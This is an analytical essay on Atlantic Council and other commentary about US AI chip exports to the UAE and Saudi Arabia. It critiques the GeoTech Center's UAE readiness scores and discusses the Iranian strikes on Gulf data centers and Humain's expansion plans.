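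### Kempe: partners will keep America ahead

Kempe's column for the Atlantic Council appeared in May 2025, during Trump's Gulf tour, and drew on conversations with senior Middle Eastern officials who had helped plan the trip. American officials had long debated whether to deny China advanced chips or just stay a generation or two ahead. Kempe declared the debate "settled". He concluded from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had surprised American competitors that winter, that China would get around the restrictions. He argued that the United States would need new investment and partners to stay ahead, and that the Gulf offered both.

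Kempe also reported that Emirati and Saudi officials said Washington had to lift its restrictions on them if they were to limit their technology ties with China. He noted that American national security officials still worried about leaks to Beijing, but he didn't address this concern.

Chinese companies can get around the controls in two ways, with different implications for policy. They may build good models with fewer or weaker chips, in which case a larger American lead in computing power helps, and Gulf money and electricity could contribute to that lead. Or they may obtain American chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad, in which case every large foreign data center is another place to rent. A month after Kempe's column, CFR pointed to ample evidence of Chinese firms reaching top American chips through shell companies and cloud providers in Southeast Asia. The suspicions about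 Megaspeed are similar.

American policy itself left a gap here. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they are located, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it left the status of those companies' foreign subsidiaries unclear for about a year, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* (2026). BIS clarified this only in May 2026. The administration, which Kempe had praised for its seriousness, tightened the controls again with the remote-access rule in November, reopening the debate he thought was settled.

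The best outside version of his argument comes from Mohammed Soliman at the Middle East Institute, which also takes money from the UAE embassy. He argues that whoever has the most computing power will lead in AI, and that the United States can outscale China only by building abroad as well as at home. CFR reports that critics of the Diffusion Rule made a related argument, that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese AI infrastructure if they couldn't get American chips.

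Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reject both arguments. They argue that American companies were already struggling to buy enough chips, so every chip sold to a Gulf company left one fewer for them. Companies did not need to build in the Gulf to get electricity, because better permitting would free up power in the United States, and Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway had plenty. China could not make enough advanced chips for its own market, let alone for export, so it could not make the Gulf a comparable offer.

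The argument that chips are scarce is strong against sales to G42 and Humain. It is weaker against chips that Microsoft or Amazon installs in Abu Dhabi, since an American company still controls those. The two Carnegie fellows object to these too, because they think cheap Gulf energy and capital would push every American developer to move abroad to keep up. That concern is about scale and doesn't rule out smaller projects. Kempe's case is strongest for data centers that American companies run, but he didn't distinguish these from the planned sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to G42.

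### Pelayo: welcome the Gulf, expect it to hedge

A week after Kempe, Joze Pelayo, an associate director at the Scowcroft Middle East Security Initiative, wrote for the Atlantic Council (2025) that the administration "should be commended" for competing for the Gulf. He reasoned that the Gulf states have capital, surplus energy, light regulation and leaders who decide quickly. He also argued that Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud had spread into the region's 5G networks, surveillance systems and other infrastructure, which made further cooperation with the United States riskier.

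He also expected Gulf leaders to keep hedging "to get the best deals from both countries", and this forecast has held up fairly well. The UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica, but Just Security found no visible Emirati concessions on relations with China or Russia in return for the July exemption. Gulf investors have also put money into projects outside both countries. MGX increased its investment in a Paris data center project built around the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. His view of the Gulf as stable has held up less well, given the Iranian attacks on data centers there in 2026.

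Pelayo's praise is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If Gulf rulers will keep dealing with China whatever Washington does, the United States needs a way to hold them to their promises about American technology, such as granting licenses in batches. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed using this method to drive a hard bargain. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best, and in return the Gulf states would stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, pass export control laws, keep American and Chinese technology apart, and let American officials check how the chips were used.

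The July rule gave up much of this leverage, but not all. G42's exemption runs out in April unless the company becomes American or BIS approves it again. Chips also age quickly, so a company that wants to stay near the frontier must keep buying new ones. Washington can change the terms before the next purchase, but it cannot easily take back the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

### Olanoff: shared technology as a path to cooperation

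The most unusual of the four arguments is venture capitalist Judd Olanoff's, which the Atlantic Council published in April 2026 as *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*. Israel, the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia all want to build AI into their economies, and all rely on American chips and cloud services. Olanoff reasoned that each would develop an economic interest in protecting this American-led system, and that this shared interest would draw them together. He thought Israel and the UAE should start, because they have had diplomatic relations since 2020. An Emirati hospital, for example, could run patient scans through an Israeli cancer-detection model.

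Saudi Arabia and Israel could cooperate indirectly through American companies, but Olanoff did not expect full diplomatic relations soon. Saudi politics made them too difficult without progress for the Palestinians, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had already secured a defense agreement and access to the best American chips "without making concessions on normalization".

The San Francisco Declaration fits Olanoff's prediction that these countries would align with American technology. It is weaker evidence that they will cooperate with one another, because a country can sign an American-led accord solely for its ties with Washington. His historical examples also offer little support, since he acknowledged that Egypt's and Jordan's peace with Israel rested on security, with economics secondary or absent. Shared technology may turn out differently, but he gave no example where it has.

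The July rule further complicates his account. It gave the UAE better access than Israel or Saudi Arabia has, and Just Security expects both countries to demand the same. Countries that depend on one supplier may be as likely to compete for its favor as to cooperate.

Olanoff's remark about the crown prince also supports much of the case made by critics who say Washington asked for too little. If chips were valuable enough to reshape the region, Washington could have bargained with them, yet Saudi Arabia got them without changing its position on the issue Olanoff cares about most. Just Security makes the same complaint about the UAE, which appears to have made no new security commitments in return for its exemption beyond the reported promise that G42 would become mostly American-owned.

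BIS could reply that the UAE had already given something in return, through its support in the Iran war and its investments in the United States. The administration may well have seen it that way, but a reward for past help gives the recipient little reason to change its behavior afterward. Just Security also raises a private motive. Before the November 2025 approvals, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency business started by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing doesn't show that the purchase influenced the licenses, but it makes it harder for the administration to persuade Congress that it judged the sales on security grounds alone.

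## How the Council assesses Emirati and Saudi AI strategy

The Atlantic Council's articles on chip exports were mostly about what the United States would gain from AI in the Gulf. The GeoTech Center's May 2026 report on the UAE instead examines how well prepared the country is. Ray and colleagues give the UAE 17.3 points out of 25, enough for the label "advanced AI power". The Council has written far less about Saudi Arabia's AI strategy, and mostly in passing, in articles on the Saudi economy.

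### How the UAE scored

Ray and colleagues divide a country's readiness for AI into five equally weighted pillars. They score two or three metrics in each pillar from 1 ("very limited") to 5 ("leading") and average them to get the pillar's score. A country whose pillar scores total 16 to 20 is "advanced", one level above "established" and one below "frontier".

| Pillar | Score | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
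| Strategic vision | 4.0 | Long-term vision statement 5, managing geopolitical competition 3 |
| Governance capacity | 3.0 | Institutional agility 3.5, ethics guidelines 2.5, regulatory clarity 3 |
| Human capital | 3.3 | National skills programs 4, immigration pathways 4, AI talent pool 2 |
| Innovation ecosystem | 3.8 | Start-ups 4.5, venture environment 4, research and development 3 |
| Industrial capacity | 3.2 | Public-private partnerships 4, data center capacity 3, energy and water 2.5 |

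These scores come from the PDF. Ray and colleagues put the total at 17.5 on the web page, but the metrics yield 17.3, an average of just under 3.5 per pillar.

Ray and colleagues are also inconsistent about the number of metrics. They write in one place that every pillar has three, which would make fifteen, and in another that pillars have "two to three". The table has fourteen, because strategic vision has only two. The UAE's best mark, a 5 for its vision statements, therefore accounts for a tenth of the total weight, compared with a fifteenth for each metric in the other pillars. This helps the UAE only slightly, since it would score about 17.1 if all fourteen metrics counted equally.

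The marks depend heavily on judgment. The Council combines international rankings with its own reading of Emirati policies and institutions, but it gives no rule for turning a ranking into a mark. Start-ups get 4.5, based partly on 21st place of 118 in one start-up index and first place of 54 in a survey of conditions for entrepreneurs. These rankings cover business in general, not just AI. Research and development gets only 3, although the UAE came 14th for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Both marks may be fair, but another team could reasonably choose different ones.

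The paper describes its scores as calibrated consistently across countries. The UAE is the first country in the series, so readers can't yet check this or tell whether 17.3 is high for a country of its kind.

The UAE would probably keep its "advanced" label if a single metric were scored differently, since a full point less on any one metric lowers the total by half a point at most. But scoring every metric half a point lower would bring the UAE down to 14.8, which is "established".

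### Plenty of money, few specialists

The UAE came fifth on Stanford University's overall index of national AI strength, behind the United States, China, Britain and India, but it was close to the bottom for concentration of AI talent. Ray and colleagues put it 22nd of 24 countries on the web page and 26th of 32 in the PDF. Expatriates make up 89 percent of the population, and the country has introduced new visas to attract and keep skilled workers. This has helped it grow quickly, but those workers can leave for a better offer elsewhere.

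The UAE government issued a national AI strategy in 2017, has development plans running to 2071, and has appointed more than fifty chief AI officers. Ray and colleagues note that these officers' authority varies. They also acknowledge that the system's speed leaves less room for public debate and independent oversight.

The UAE is weaker on regulation. Its 2024 AI charter sets out twelve ethical priorities but is nonbinding. The country has a data protection law modeled on the European Union's. Dubai has its own rules on AI in healthcare and self-driving vehicles, but they do not apply in the free zones, which are business districts with their own regulations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that ranks countries on AI and democratic values, put the UAE in its fourth tier, citing weak independent oversight and a lack of laws on algorithmic transparency.

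Planned data center capacity far exceeds what exists. Ray and colleagues put current capacity at 414 megawatts, a figure from an October 2025 market study of data centers that rent out space. The planned UAE–US AI Campus would have 5 gigawatts, about twelve times as much. The UAE is one of the most water-stressed countries, and cooling data centers in the Gulf summer takes a lot of water. The International Energy Agency estimates that Gulf states may have to double their electricity generation capacity to support AI.

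The report makes three recommendations for the UAE:

- Protect data centers at home against physical attack, and invest in shared ones outside the region.
- Open channels for industry and civil society to comment on AI rules.
- Create a single licensing system for data centers, with required standards for water and power use.

All three recommendations respond to problems the authors describe, but none addresses the AI talent pool, which got the lowest mark. The first opens with congressional concern about Chinese AI companies, then turns to where the UAE should build, without advising the UAE on how to handle its Chinese partners.

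### The funders and the ambassador

Google paid for the report, which cites AI for All, a training program Google runs with the UAE, as evidence of the country's progress on skills. The report discloses Google's support alongside that example. It gives the UAE's skills programs a 4. Other UAE programs could justify that score, and AI for All was still under way when the report came out, so it could provide little evidence of results.

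The day after publication, Ambassador Yousef al-Otaiba, whose embassy funds the GeoTech Center's other work, gave a keynote in Washington. In the UAE Embassy's text of the speech, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026), he thanks Google and the Council for hosting the event. He also thanks "Karan", apparently Karan Bhatia, a Google policy executive whom the report lists as a Council director. If so, the same person had a role at the funder, the publisher and the launch. This doesn't mean he influenced the findings, and the Council's policy gives the Council control over them.

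Al-Otaiba welcomed the report's praise for the UAE's AI "playbook" but thought it "may understate the case." He recommended the Emirati approach to all countries that want trustworthy AI quickly, not just emerging markets. Ray and colleagues are more careful, writing that emerging markets should not treat the UAE as "a template to copy wholesale" and that the approach is easiest to copy for countries that already have committed leaders, digital infrastructure and capable administrators. The ambassador did not mention the criticisms of Emirati oversight, water use or talent.

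Al-Otaiba also told the audience, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." The report, by contrast, describes a country balancing between the United States and China. Both accounts can be true because they cover different things. Al-Otaiba was talking about American technology, and the UAE has clearly chosen American suppliers for the most advanced chips. Ray and colleagues were describing the whole country, including large companies that still work with Chinese partners, and in that wider sense the UAE does hedge. Al-Otaiba never mentioned China in the speech, so he did not answer that part of the report.

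Emirati officials have since used more modest wording. Dent (2026) writes in *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* that the UAE has publicly committed to the United States as its "primary" technology partner, which leaves room for others.

### The strikes on Gulf data centers

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The attacks disrupted financial and other online services across the region. Atalan writes in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that a strike in April damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation again. Iran also threatened the Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed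 Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

In September, Amazon was still unable to restore its Bahrain facility and one of its UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Some customers lost data permanently. Amazon divides its data centers in each region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this system offers limited protection when an attack destroys several facilities in the same region.

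That experience supports the GeoTech Center's advice to invest in data centers outside the region. Trisha Ray, the report's lead author, also told reporters that some operators were discussing building underground, according to Briefs. The report does not address what dispersal would mean for the UAE–US AI Campus, which would put 5 gigawatts on one site. It also does not cover the cables that connect Gulf data centers to their customers. Reinforcing data centers in Abu Dhabi would not protect these cables. According to Fortune (2026), seventeen submarine cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

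Other Council staff gave reporters different impressions of how the war would affect investment. In a CNBC interview quoted by Scroll.in, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a senior director, said the region "remains attractive" because of its capital, energy and government support. Ginger Matchett, a Council geostrategist, said the war was leaving data center investment "up in the air", according to KTVZ.

The fullest argument that the strikes change little comes from outside the Council, in Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026). Soliman gives three reasons why the Gulf's appeal has survived: its sovereign funds can wait decades for a return, its energy is cheap, and it is close to users in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. A data request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds for a round trip to the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 to the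 American East Coast. He also argues that air defenses can protect data centers. By his figures, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and about 95 percent failed to hit anything. He repeated the case in July in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026).

His best argument is about money. He notes that the investment firm Brookfield confirmed during the war that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. The interception figures are less reassuring than he suggests, because the remaining 5 percent came to 403 missiles and drones, and only a few hits put Amazon's facilities out of service for months. He published the figures before Amazon's losses in September were known. His point about distance also favors India, an obvious rival to the Gulf that is even closer to South Asian users. Atalan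 reports that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks as Gulf customers looked for alternatives.

CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, by Joseph Farsakh, raises a different worry, that close ties with Washington made the UAE a target. Farsakh argues that Iran hit Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely because they had kept more distance from Washington and Israel. He expects Gulf states to seek more independence, though not to move their technology investments elsewhere. But that distance did not spare Qatar and Kuwait the economic costs of the war. Farsakh himself cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink their economies by as much as 14 percent each, against about 5 percent for the UAE.

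Atalan expects delays and more backup sites abroad, with few outright cancellations. This seems most likely, given how much Gulf governments have already committed and how long Amazon's outages lasted. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that, within weeks of the first strikes, investors expected the UAE to stay active in AI, even if it had to look abroad for sites.

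### Saudi Arabia and Humain

The Council's main writer on Saudi AI strategy is Khalid Azim, who directs its MENA Futures Lab. In a February 2026 article, he argued that the kingdom's future depends less on how much capital it raises than on whether it turns that capital into skills. About 23 percent of Saudi citizens are between 10 and 24, and only 3 percent are 65 or older. A young workforce can raise living standards if people find productive work, but many could end up underemployed.

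Azim discusses AI only briefly. He mentions that Humain invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI shortly before its merger with SpaceX, and he expects the stake could bring a very large financial return. This is an odd success for him to pick, because he argues that investment should transfer knowledge and build skills at home, and he does not explain how a share in an American company would do either.

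He had gone a little further in the Atlantic Council's *Saudi Arabia's next horizon* in November 2025, where he listed AI among the fields in which the kingdom is short of skilled people and called for apprenticeships and vocational training. He also proposed a yearly "talent scorecard" covering employment, women in technology, the survival of small companies and patents. The scorecard would be a useful check on the whole economy, but none of its measures is specific to AI. Neither article discusses the risk of chips leaking to China or mentions the Council's Saudi donors.

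Azim's approach points to a real difference between the two countries. The UAE has filled its shortage of specialists mainly with foreigners, while Saudi Arabia has a large young population to train. The GeoTech Center could use its method to test how well each country's approach is working if it also scores Saudi Arabia.

Saudi Arabia has slightly more data center capacity than the UAE, according to published figures. MCIT, the Saudi communications and technology ministry, counted 467 megawatts in early 2026. The Emirati figure comes from a market study, which may not have counted the same things. Dent, a former Pentagon official now at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, still considers Abu Dhabi ahead in AI infrastructure and investment. Saudi Arabia's advantages are a much larger domestic market and more land.

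Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to Soliman, and about 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Atalan. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that work has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. In October the company announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

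Paying for all this will be difficult. Soliman puts the cost of one gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, so Humain's target for 2030 alone would cost $57 billion to $95 billion. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported new financing in November that would cover about 2 percent of the cost of a single gigawatt at the low end of his range. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that Humain is also preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking billions from outside investors, and warns that it may struggle to find enough customers.

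Azim anticipated part of this problem in his November 2025 article. He cited an estimate that the Saudi government needed oil at about $98 a barrel to balance its budget, and warned that large projects were competing for money. He was writing about developments such as Neom, the new city in the desert, but the warning applies equally to Humain.

Saudi Arabia also keeps ties with both the United States and China. Most of Humain's partners are American, and in one week around the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, which ran into September, it announced deals with AMD, Cisco, Microsoft and Amazon. Dent lists several Chinese deals from the same period, including an Arabic-language AI model built on technology from the Chinese company MiniMax. She attributes them to other Saudi companies, but the news story she links to for the model names Humain in its headline. Using a Chinese model means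 that Humain works with both sides, like the large Emirati companies in the GeoTech Center's report, though it does not by itself give China access to American chips.

Dent proposes giving Saudi Arabia better access to American technology in stages, provided it allows checks on how buyers use the chips and accepts enforceable limits on Chinese access. Azim's two articles contain no comparable proposal for American policy.
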